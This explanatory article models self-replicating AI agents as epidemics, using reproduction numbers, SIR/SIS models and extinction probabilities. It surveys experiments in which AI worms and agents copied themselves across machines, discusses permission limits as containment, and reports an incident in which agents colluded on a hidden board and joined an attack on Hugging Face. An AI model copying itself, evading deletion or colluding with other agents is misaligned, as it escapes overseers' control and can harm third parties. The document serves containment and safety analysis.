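# Epidemic models of AI agents that copy themselves while people find and delete them

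## What it means to treat AI copying as an epidemic

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out by running commands, sending messages or operating other software. Some agents can start copies of themselves on other machines. If people look for these copies and delete the ones they find, when do the copies die out?

A disease spreads as long as each patient infects, on average, more than one other person before recovering, dying or going into isolation, and it fades once that average drops below one. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. For AI agents, R is the average number of new copies that one copy starts before it stops for good. It depends on how long copies survive as well as how fast they copy themselves. A copy that starts one new copy a week and survives for two months leaves eight or nine successors, whereas one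 that starts a new copy every day but survives only twelve hours leaves half a successor on average, so the number of copies shrinks.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics goes back to Edinburgh in the 1920s. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) showed that an epidemic can end while there are still people left to infect and the germ has not weakened. The usual explanations had been that nobody was left to catch the disease or that the germ had weakened. In their model, sick people infect others until they recover or die, and a single removal rate covers both outcomes. An epidemic grows only while there are enough susceptible people that a patient is more likely to infect someone than to recover or die. Below this threshold, an imported case may cause a few more cases but not an epidemic. Kermack and McKendrick also warned that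 when a population is close to its threshold, a slight rise in infectivity can cause a large outbreak.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this reasoning to computer viruses in 1991. Prakash and colleagues, in later work on epidemic thresholds, count them among the first to do so. White, Kephart and Chess explain the models in *Computer Viruses* (1995). Each day an infected machine has some chance of passing the virus on, called the birth rate, and some chance that its owner finds and removes it, called the death rate. If the death rate exceeds the birth rate, the virus may reach a few machines but eventually dies out.

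IBM researchers followed several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, for six years. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses ever turned up in an incident there. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses falling below the epidemic threshold. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to contain copying software by deleting it, but White and colleagues add that although anti-virus software worked very well inside particular organisations, the large worldwide rises and falls in virus prevalence came mainly from changes in the computing environment. The Brain virus spread when people started their PCs from floppy disks, and it declined because PCs with hard disks took over and lowered its birth rate. Better deletion had little to do with the decline.

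AI evaluation took up self-copying in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI system has this capability to the extent that it can, without help,

- make money,
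- turn money or other resources into computing power,
- install its own weights (the numbers that define a model) and supporting software on new systems and improve itself,
- notice when a strategy fails and try another.

"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" defines autonomous replication and adaptation without requiring that a system be able to escape from its developer, so the concept also covers systems whose weights someone has already leaked or stolen. The concern is that it becomes hard to bound what a system might do once it has years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The four agents tested completed only the easiest of twelve tasks.

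This line of work concerned what an agent could do and mostly left out deletion. Anthropic's version of the concept, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), even specified survival "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". That simplification was reasonable while agents could not copy themselves at all, but it is less reasonable now. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed models installing weights and supporting software on new hosts in a test network, and a successful replica could repeat the process. An epidemic model includes human intervention as a rate, which someone has to estimate.

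### How the terms carry over

| In an epidemic | With AI agents |
|---|---|
| Infected person | Running copy, together with the host it runs on |
| Susceptible person | Open host: a machine or account on which a copy could start |
| Contact | Copying attempt |
| Infection | Attempt that produces a new working copy |
| Recovery, death or isolation | Deletion, or cutting the copy off for good |
| Vaccination | Patching, or otherwise closing a host in advance |

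The match is good enough to calculate with, but several rows are looser than they look.

Contact is probably the loosest part of the analogy. Kermack and McKendrick assumed that everyone is equally susceptible at the start. The teaching version of their model in the simulation program NetLogo makes two further assumptions explicit, that nobody enters or leaves the population and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. An AI agent can select its targets and try again after a failure. If it has money, it can rent a machine, so the supply of open hosts may grow during the outbreak. But uneven contact can also slow the spread. White and colleagues found that when people exchange software mainly with their neighbours, a computer virus above the epidemic threshold may spread roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

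The comparison with recovery is loose in a different way. Most patients get better whether or not a doctor finds them, but a copy has no immune system working against it. Copies do sometimes stop without anyone deleting them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts exhausted computing budgets and lost access as losses, alongside detection and shutdown. The cause of a loss doesn't affect the calculation of R, but it matters a good deal when judging human deletion, because the number of copies may fall for reasons that have little to do with the people searching for them.

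Patching gives weaker protection than a good vaccine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, built around an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Older worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, and patching those flaws stopped them. This worm worked out a separate attack for each machine, so a patched machine may be harder to infect but still vulnerable through other flaws.

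### Whether a cleared host can be taken again

Compartment models sort a population into groups and track the flow between them. The two basic models differ in what happens to a host after someone clears it. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a cleared host can't be infected again. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), it can be reinfected immediately. The R in SIR is unrelated to the reproduction number.

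| Group | SIR | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Open hosts, x | dx/dt = −κxy | dx/dt = −κxy + δy |
| Hosts running a copy, y | dy/dt = κxy − δy | dy/dt = κxy − δy |
| Closed hosts, z | dz/dt = δy | none |

Here δ is the removal rate, the chance per day that a running copy stops for good. κ measures how easily a copy takes an open host. The product κx is the copying rate, the average number of new copies that one copy starts per day. It falls as open hosts run out.

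Suppose there are 1,000 open hosts and one copy appears. While nearly all hosts are open, each copy makes a new one every two days on average, and people take four days on average to delete it. Each early copy therefore makes an average of two more before people delete it. If every deletion also closes the host, as in SIR, the number of running copies peaks at roughly 150, when about 500 hosts remain open, and the outbreak ends after reaching about 800 hosts. If people delete copies at the same speed but leave the hosts open, as in SIS, the number of copies climbs to 500 and stays there, because about 125 new copies start each day and people delete about 125.

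Researchers have long applied both models to computer viruses. White and colleagues used SIS, in which cleaned machines can be infected again, and *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) likewise treats them as infections that leave no lasting immunity. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for Virus Spread on Networks*, used SIR, with "removed" meaning cured and no longer susceptible. The choice depends on how people remove the agents. SIS fits if they delete an agent but leave its way in open, while SIR comes closer if they also fix the weakness. The fix need not be permanent, because SIR also works when immunity fades more slowly than the epidemic wave passes (*A Quantum-Compliant Formulation for Network Epidemic Control*, 2025). A real clean-up would probably be a mixture. The choice has little effect on whether an outbreak takes off, because the two models behave almost identically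 in the first days, when almost every host is still vulnerable.

### What counts as a copy

Measuring how many successors a copy leaves requires a definition of what to count. Crawley and Tanaka, who offer the most careful definition so far, count active AI systems that can help add further systems to the population. They do not count machines, processes or calls to a model. Copying a file of weights, obtaining computing power or restarting a system adds to the count only if it results in one more active system of this kind. A controlling agent and its internal helpers count as one unit when they act as one system.

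A copy here means one running agent that can help start further agents. Weights saved on a disk but not running are a stored copy, which may matter greatly later but starts no new agents in that state.

The experiment by Guan and colleagues shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. In each of fifteen seven-day runs, they released their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained control of 23.1 machines but got a replica running on only 20.4, so counting compromised machines would overstate the number of copies by about 13%. Counting machines that hold the language model would understate it, because only machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU) can run the model, and replicas elsewhere send their queries to one of those. Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, the correct figure is 20.4, since each replica is a separate agent that looks for further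 targets.

The other figures are still useful. A replica on a small device depends on a GPU machine elsewhere, so clearing that machine may disable several copies at once, at least until they find another. A count of machines under control shows how many still need to be cleaned. But an estimate of R will be wrong if it takes new copies from one count and removals from another.

### Three things that can spread

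Reports of "self-replicating AI" cover at least three different processes, and people would have to remove something different in each.

One kind of self-copying reproduces the whole model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. The files are large: a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 16-bit precision. The new host also needs the hardware to run the model. But the copy doesn't depend on an outside model provider, and it can keep working on a local network without internet access. People can't switch it off remotely by closing a provider account, so they have to reach the hosts.

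A much lighter form of copying involves only text. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that drew wide attention in early 2026, get their character, aims and memory from a few text files totalling around 50 kilobytes. The framework is free to download, and the agent calls a model that someone else runs over the internet. Such an agent replicates by placing its files on another server and starting the framework there. Agents that do this outside human control have become known as "personality self-replicators". Almost any cheap server can host one, so copying should be easier than with model weights. Removal can be easier too, because the company that runs the model can stop many copies at once by refusing their calls, provided it can tell them apart from its ordinary customers. That advantage shrinks if the same files work with an open-weight model on hardware the company does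 not control.

In the remaining process, instructions spread between agents that are already running, and no new agents are started. An agent receives the instructions through messages, shared files or memory, then begins to act on them and pass them along. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) defines R for this case as the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes a single agent session as the unit and adds an "exposed" state for sessions that have received a harmful fragment but not yet acted on it. Its "recovered" state covers sessions that correct themselves and sessions that someone quarantines or resets, and a reset session can become susceptible again. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses an SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model to allow for this return to susceptibility. Removal here means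 clearing an agent's context or memory, and the agent may keep running.

Crawley and Tanaka count an agent recruited in this way as an addition to the population, citing an incident at OpenAI. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues are cautious about how the agents came together, since a strategy may have passed from agent to agent, or many agents may have reached the same board independently or from common inputs. An estimate of R should include only agents recruited by other agents, so 700 may not be the size of an outbreak.

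The pool of possible hosts also differs. Whole models can spread only to machines powerful enough to run them, while text-file agents can use nearly any server. Instructions can spread only to agents that are already running and connected, and *AgentWorm* assumes 40,000 of these in its projections. A copying rate measured for one of these processes is therefore a poor guide to the others, even when the underlying model is the same.

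## The threshold: copies made against copies removed

The simplest model of spread needs only the copying rate, β, and the removal rate, δ, both per day. If N copies are running, together they start βN new copies a day, and δN of them stop. The number of copies therefore changes at the rate

dN/dt = βN − δN = (β − δ)N.

The solution is exponential, N(t) = N(0)e^((β − δ)t). The number of copies grows if β > δ and shrinks if β < δ.

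The reproduction number R is the average number of new copies a copy makes before it is removed, and it follows from the same two rates. A copy that faces the same chance of removal every day lasts 1/δ days on average. It makes β new copies a day, so R = β/δ. The number of copies grows only when R is above 1, which means β is above δ.

In the earlier example a copy starts a new one every two days on average, so β is 0.5 a day. The outcome then depends on how long copies last:

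| Mean life of a copy | δ (per day) | R | r = β − δ (per day) | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | 0.5 | −0.50 | halves every 1.4 days |
| 1.5 days | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.17 | halves every 4.2 days |
| 2 days | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | level on average |
| 2.5 days | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.10 | doubles every 6.9 days |
| 4 days | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | doubles every 2.8 days |
| 8 days | 0.125 | 4 | 0.375 | doubles every 1.8 days |

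The break-even life is two days, the average time a running copy takes to make another. Small differences around that figure determine whether the copies die out or multiply. If 100 copies are running and people delete each one after 1.5 days on average, the expected number left after a month is below one. If deletion takes four days, the expected number is about 180,000, provided the hosts don't run out.

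A founding copy can still leave descendants below the threshold. It has R successors on average, those have R² between them, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R) copies including the founder. That is four copies when R is 0.75 and twenty when R is 0.95.

### Growth and speed

R counts successors per generation, while the growth rate r measures change per day. If agents copied themselves twice as fast and people deleted them twice as fast, the four-day case would have β = 1 and δ = 0.5. R would still be 2, but r would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 a day and the doubling time would fall from 2.8 days to 1.4. People would have to stop the same share of copying, but would have half as long to organise it.

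Anyone watching a real outbreak will probably see r first, as a rising count of copies. Calculating R from r requires the generation interval, the time from the start of a copy to the start of a copy it makes. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that the result depends on how these intervals vary as well as on their average. With constant rates of copying and removal, R = 1 + r/δ. If every interval has the same length T, R = e^(rT), the highest value possible for a given r and average interval.

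The two formulas can give very different values of R. For hepatitis C, with growth of 0.096 a year and an average interval of 20 years, Wallinga and Lipsitch obtained an R of 2.9 from the linear formula and 6.8 from the exponential one. In the running example, where r = 0.25 and the average interval is four days, R is 2 if the rates are constant and at most 2.7 if they are not. People would have to prevent half of all new copies if R is 2, and 63% if it is 2.7.

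These details don't change which side of the threshold an outbreak is on, because the growth rate r is positive whenever the reproduction number R is above 1. But a rising count of detected copies shows that R is above 1 only if the rise reflects real spread. White and colleagues describe how reports of computer viruses rose to unprecedented levels in the two weeks before 6 March 1992, when the Michelangelo virus was due to erase data. The reports rose because frightened users had bought anti-virus software and were finding infections that had been there for days or weeks, not because viruses were spreading faster. A search for AI copies could produce the same false growth in its first weeks.

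### The same rule in terms of attempts

A copying rate combines how often an agent tries to copy itself with how often it succeeds. Crawley and Tanaka separate the two. They divide time into rounds of average length τ, and in each round every copy makes one attempt. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ new copies on average. Over the same round the population loses a fraction μ of its members. When copies work independently, this gives

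τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ),

so the population grows only if q is above μ/κ. In the earlier notation β is κq/τ, δ is μ/τ and R is κq/μ.

Suppose each copy in the running example makes two attempts a day, and one attempt in four succeeds and yields one new copy. This gives the same copying rate of 0.5 a day. With a mean life of four days, an eighth of the copies disappear in each half-day round, so the critical success rate is 12.5%, well below the actual rate of 25%. With a mean life of 1.5 days, a third disappear per round, so the critical rate is about 33% and 25% is too low.

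This version of the rule makes it easier to compare countermeasures. Patching hosts lowers q, restricting what an agent can reach from a captured machine lowers κ, and faster deletion raises μ. Halving q has the same effect on R as doubling μ. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

Whether a population of independent copies grows or shrinks does not depend on the number of copies, N, because additions and losses are both proportional to N. If the success rate is below μ/κ, ten thousand copies will decline in the same proportion as ten. This changes if copies help one another, a case Crawley and Tanaka treat separately.

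### What chance does to a small outbreak

The growth equation describes averages, but a few copies may do much better or worse than average. A branching process accounts for this by letting each copy leave a random number of successors.

The chance that a single founder's line dies out follows from what happens to it first. With constant rates, its first event is removal with probability δ/(β + δ) and copying with probability β/(β + δ). Removal ends the line. Copying leaves two copies, and both of their lines must die out. If x is the chance that one copy's line dies out, then

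x = δ/(β + δ) + (β/(β + δ))x².

The solutions are x = 1 and x = δ/β, or 1/R. When R is above 1, the smaller solution applies. With R = 2, a third of copies stop before copying themselves, and half of all founders' lines eventually die out, even though the expected number of copies doubles every 2.8 days.

Several founders make extinction much less likely, because every founder's line has to die out. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the standard estimate for the chance of a major epidemic from n founders, 1 − (1/R)^n. Epidemiologists used it during the West African Ebola epidemic to estimate the risk of sustained transmission if the virus reached Nigeria. For ten copies, the chance that all the lines die out is about 0.1% at R = 2 and 39% at R = 1.1.

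A failed outbreak is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. If single copies escaped on three separate occasions with R = 2, all three outbreaks would die out by chance one time in eight. Few outbreaks end at an intermediate size. Thompson and colleagues calculated outcomes for the SIR model, where a cleared host can't be taken again, with 1,000 hosts, one founder and R = 2. Nearly every outbreak reached either at most 20 hosts or between 700 and 860.

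*Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* states that a branching process is certain to die out when R is 1 or less, except in the trivial case where every individual has exactly one successor. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies this result to unauthorised AI copies. If each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, the expected number of copies in a line tends to zero. The probability that any copy is still running can't exceed that expected number, so it also tends to zero.

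Even when extinction is certain, it may take a long time. Suppose that 100 copies are running and β is 0.5 a day. With a mean life of 1.5 days, R is 0.75 and it takes about 37 days to reach a 95% chance that all the copies are gone. With a mean life of 1.9 days, R is 0.95 and it takes about 174 days. At exactly R = 1, it takes more than ten years. Ending an outbreak within weeks therefore requires an R well below the threshold.

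### When hosts run out

Growth above the threshold can't continue once most hosts are taken. In the SIS model, where a cleared host is immediately open again, a copying attempt fails if it lands on a host that already has a copy. If a share i of the hosts is occupied, each copy starts new ones at the rate β(1 − i). Numbers level off when this equals the removal rate:

β(1 − i) = δ, so i = 1 − δ/β = 1 − 1/R.

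With R = 2, half the hosts are occupied, which gives the plateau of 500 copies on 1,000 hosts in the earlier example. White and colleagues simulated a virus on 100 machines with a birth rate five times its death rate. The number of infected machines rose and then levelled off, and the formula gives a level of about 80.

According to the Institute for Disease Modeling's *Introduction to disease modeling*, 1 − 1/R is also the critical vaccination threshold, the share of a population that has to be immune to prevent spread. For AI agents with R = 2, permanently closing a little over half the hosts in advance would prevent spread, provided the agents don't seek out the hosts that remain open.

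At the plateau each copy leaves one successor on average. A steady count can therefore mean that the agents have run short of hosts while deletion is still too slow to eliminate them. The number of deletions per day is also hard to interpret as a measure of a team's progress, because it rises and then falls as people delete copies sooner. On 1,000 hosts, people delete about 94 copies a day at the plateau if copies last eight days, 125 if they last four days, and 80 if they last 2.5 days. The total peaks at four days, with 500 copies still running, and is lower at 2.5 days because only 200 copies are left to find.

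### How a permission setting can fix R

In some systems, an agent needs approval to start another agent, so the operator can change R without deleting anything. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models an agent that makes b attempts to start others, each approved with probability p. The average number of offspring is bp, so the population is certain to die out only if p is at most 1/b.

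This is the rule q = μ/κ in another form. A copy in the running example makes two attempts a day for four days, or eight in total, so the critical success rate is 1/8, the 12.5% found above. Faster deletion and stricter approval can partly replace each other. If people delete copies after 1.5 days, each copy makes three attempts on average, and the permission system can approve up to a third of them without the number of copies growing.

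Takashita checked the threshold by simulation, counting a population as escaped once it reached 100,000 agents. When each agent made eight attempts to copy itself, no population escaped at an average of 0.9 offspring per agent, and 21% escaped at an average of 1.1. A permission system that refused 81% of requests still let through an average of 1.5 per agent, and 65% of populations escaped, so an operator could see mostly refusals in the log even though the agents were not contained.

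The threshold depends only on the average number of successors per agent, but the chance that a few copies become many depends on the whole distribution. With two attempts per agent and a 75% approval rate, the average is also 1.5, but 89% of the populations escaped. In the constant-rate model, a single founder with an R of 1.5 has only a one-in-three chance of lasting success. The odds differ because successors are spread more evenly in the first case, where only one agent in sixteen leaves none. Under constant rates, some copies disappear within hours and others last for weeks, and two in five leave no successors.

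Above the threshold, Takashita recommends a limit on the total number of agents ever started. Without a limit, about 90% of populations with an average of two offspring escaped. A limit of 4,096 stopped all of them. That result is true almost by definition, since a system that can start only 4,096 agents can't reach 100,000. The limit is still useful because nobody has to know b or p to apply it, though every agent's requests must pass through one counter.

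Evidence on how often people approve agents' requests is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern routine commands, and the figure doesn't isolate requests to start other agents. But if users approved those requests at the same rate and each agent made two, R would be 1.94.

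In another Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If these rates applied to requests for unauthorised copies, human review would keep R below 1 only if each agent made a single request, whereas the automated check would keep it below 1 with up to nine requests per agent. Both limits are probably optimistic, because Takashita's calculation assumes that approvals are independent, and an agent that can reword a refused request may do better on its next attempt.

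*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) considers agents that start many helpers in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't cause the harm in question. Only some helpers later receive authority to act outside it. Wang's "authority reproduction number" is the average number of helpers an agent starts times the chance that each receives authority. If each agent starts twenty helpers and 4% of them receive authority, the number is 0.8, and the expected total of agents with authority is five.

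Wang also shows how the threshold affects the risk of catastrophe, assuming that each agent with authority independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. Below the threshold, the risk from the whole line is roughly that chance divided by 1 − R, or 0.4% at R = 0.75. With the offspring distribution of the constant-rate model, the risk is about 3% at R = 1. At R = 2 it is at least 50%, however small each agent's chance is, because half of all lines grow without limit and eventually include an agent that causes a catastrophe.

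Existing software has settings of this kind. OpenClaw allows each agent session five active children by default and also limits how many generations can follow. The limit of five would not keep R below 1 by itself, and an agent can start more children as earlier ones finish, since only active ones count. The limit on generations does end each line of descent. In Claude Code, an administrator can prevent all delegation to subagents by blocking the tool that starts them, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains. Many of these subagents are internal helpers and wouldn't count as separate copies. All such settings bind only agents that run under the software enforcing them, so they don't restrict a copy that an agent starts elsewhere under different settings.

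### What the simple model assumes

The calculation R = β/δ treats both rates as constant, but an agent may need time before it can copy itself, and people may find nothing for weeks and then delete copies quickly. Removal after a fixed time also changes the relationship between R and r. Even a well-organised search has limited capacity. If the team in the SIS example can delete at most 100 copies a day, the plateau rises from 500 copies to about 724. Thompson and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a disease outbreak takes off from whether it exceeds the resources for treating it.

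The model also treats copies as independent. Ten founders that all rely on one stolen account may all stop when its owner closes it, which would put their chance of extinction closer to a single founder's 50% than to 0.1%. Dependence can also help the agents survive, if copies share what they learn or restart one another.

Hosts are assumed to be plentiful, which is reasonable for the first few generations but less so as the spread continues. The SIS calculation relaxes this assumption but still treats every host as equally easy to reach.

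Treating all copies as identical may be the most misleading simplification. Suppose that 95 of 100 copies last 1.5 days on average, the other five last four days because they are harder to find, and each copy passes its type on to its successors. The average R at the start is 0.81, which looks safe. The total falls to about 57 copies over the first six days, and anyone watching would conclude that deletion was working. The total then starts to rise, because by then about 23 of the remaining copies are the harder-to-find type, whose number doubles every 2.8 days.

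## Estimating how fast agents copy themselves onto new machines

The running example assumes a copying rate of one new copy every two days. Several experiments now make it possible to check that assumption, although most report the share of attempts that end with a working copy rather than the copying rate.

### From a success rate to a copying rate

How fast an agent copies itself depends on both its success rate and its average time per attempt, which has to include failed attempts and the search for a target. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts but needs a week for each one starts about 0.11 new copies a day, while one that succeeds only 5% of the time but makes an attempt every hour starts 1.2 a day.

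The new copy must also be able to copy itself in turn. If an attempt takes T days on average and succeeds with probability q, and a share f of the new copies can continue the process, then

β = qf/T.

This is the earlier formula κq/τ for attempts that yield at most one copy, with f in place of κ. It holds only while open hosts remain within reach. A copy that can reach eight machines leaves at most eight successors, however quickly it works, so an experiment on a handful of machines can't show how long the early copying rate would last.

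RepliBench, an early evaluation published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests the component skills of self-replication separately and does not try to supply all these numbers. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, replicating onto new computing power and staying there. The five models tested succeeded on many components but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did well at obtaining computing power from providers but struggled to replicate onto it and keep their access.

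The scoring also makes RepliBench hard to convert into a rate. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten tries at each task, but a model can reach that pass rate with a 6.7% chance of success per try.

### The Toronto worm

The experiment by Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, described earlier, comes closest to measuring copying speed directly, because it ran for a fixed time and the replicas did the later copying themselves. The researchers gave each of the 33 hosts a weakness common in real systems. In a week, the worm placed replicas on an average of 20.4 hosts, give or take 3.2. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

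Including the founder, the population grew from 1 to about 21 in a week. If growth was exponential, r = ln(21.4)/7, or about 0.44 a day, and the doubling time was about 1.6 days. Nobody was deleting copies, so r equals β here. Variation between runs hardly affects r, which would be 0.41 with 17 hosts instead of 20, and 0.46 with 24.

The estimate of 0.44 is probably too low for how fast the worm copies when hosts are plentiful, because most of the network already had a replica by the end of the week. If each attempt was equally likely to land on any machine and failed if the machine already had a copy, the same counts imply an initial β of about 0.58. If only the 23 or so hosts that the worm managed to take over were ever vulnerable to it, β comes to about 0.74. The estimate also depends on when the copies were made. If the worm had reached its 20 hosts in four days and then stalled, growth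 over those four days would have been about 0.77 a day.

The assumed rate of 0.5 a day is therefore close to what this worm achieved. The spread stops if copies last less than the break-even life of 1/β on average, so people would have had to remove copies within an average of 1.3 to 2.3 days to stop the worm on this network.

Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI* that the worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it about 53% of the time, and then installed a replica 88% of the time, using helper tools that the researchers had prepared. Multiplied together, these rates give a full attack about a 37% chance of success. The worm still reached 62% of the hosts, probably because it made repeated attempts, so a host that withstood one copy could still be infected by another. If 37% is the chance per attempt and β was 0.58, an average attempt took about 15 hours.

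Newly disclosed flaws can also let agents enter hosts during an outbreak that they couldn't enter before. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

### Palisade's chains of copies

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade measured the success rates of nine named models and one predecessor over more than a thousand runs. In each run, an agent had to take over one server with a single planted weakness and get a model running there. A run counted as successful if the new installation answered queries. Many runs ended immediately because the model refused the task, so the success rates depend on whether refusals count as failures.

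| Agent | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 13% | 13% |
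| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Within nine months, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% to 81%. The older models mostly failed after the break-in. Opus 4 took over the server in every run but rarely got a model running on it. Going from 81% to 100% would raise β by less than a quarter, so any larger increase would have to come from faster attempts or a better supply of hosts. Open-weight models have more room to improve. Qwen3.6-35B reached 13%, while its predecessor of the same size never succeeded.

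The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B because their own models' weights are not public, so their results are not rates of self-copying. Even if Opus 4.6 succeeds 81% of the time, its successors would be Qwen agents and would copy at Qwen's rate.

For Qwen3.5-122B, Air and colleagues also tested later hops (steps from one machine to the next), starting each new round from a machine that an earlier agent had set up. Success fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, but the targets differed between hops, so the decline may not mean that the copies were getting worse. These rates exclude refusals, which ranged from none on the second hop to 78% on the third. Counting refusals as failures lowers third-hop success to 1.4%.

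The timing comes from a separate demonstration, in which Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on a rented machine and then copied itself through three more, on three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes. That is about 54 minutes a hop, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for a replication in general. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, an agent can make about 27 attempts a day. β is then about 9 a day at a success rate of 33% and about 1.7 a day at the third-hop rate of 6%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the third-hop β to about 0.4 a day.

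These rates are far above the Toronto estimate mainly because the agents had much less to do. Air and colleagues gave each agent the name of its target, which was always vulnerable and had suitable hardware. The Toronto worm had to work out which of 33 machines it could take over and how.

Palisade also published a simulator that projects the spread from the success rates and times Palisade measured. Live in the Future reports a maximum of 13,000 replicas in twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which Palisade presents as an upper bound, not a forecast. That is roughly the result if every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes and 81% succeed, because the number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each of sixteen rounds. This growth requires an endless supply of known, vulnerable machines with powerful graphics processors, and it requires that nobody deletes any copies.

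It also requires every replica to be as capable as Opus 4.6. If one Opus agent keeps succeeding 81% of the time while its Qwen3.5-122B replicas succeed 19% of the time, the total after twelve hours is about 65.

### Anthropic's small devices

Both experiments needed machines with powerful graphics processors to run the model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examined whether cheap consumer devices would be enough. They are concerned that a model small enough to run on such devices would have far more potential hosts.

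A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each holding part of the model. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory and costs about $55, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

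Together the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If a copying attempt required 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, just generating them would take about three days. Each copy also needs 15 boxes to run, so the agent must take over 15 more to copy itself once.

The copying test used different equipment, eight connected cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Zhou and Freeman started a worm on one machine and instructed it to spread to the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 96%.

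The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two limits of the experiment. The imitation devices had an opening that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The model directing the spread also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small to run it. The eight installations had working models but relied on this outside one to decide what to do, so it is doubtful whether they count as eight copies if a copy is an agent that can itself help to start others.

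β may rise as copies learn from earlier ones. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If set-up is the limiting step, that would nearly double the copying rate. In the running example, β would rise from 0.5 to about 0.93 a day and, with people deleting copies after 1.5 days on average, R would rise from 0.75 to 1.4. A line that was likely to die out could then start to grow if it lasted long enough for its notes to improve set-up. An estimate of β based only on first-generation copies would be too low for later generations.

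Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on small devices to be slow, with "a doubling time of days". This is a projection for a system that does not yet exist, and none of their main results measures growth over time. If "days" means two to seven days, the growth rate without deletion would be between 0.10 and 0.35 a day. They also estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those models will match GLM-5.2 on the copying test by the end of 2026. As of October, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

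### How much the test conditions inflate the estimates

The estimates differ by a factor of almost a hundred:

| Basis | β (per day) | Break-even life of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm, simple exponential growth | 0.44 | 2.3 days |
| Toronto worm, allowing for the shortage of hosts | 0.58 to 0.74 | 1.3 to 1.7 days |
| Palisade, Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | 9 | 2.7 hours |
| Palisade, Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 1.7 | 14 hours |
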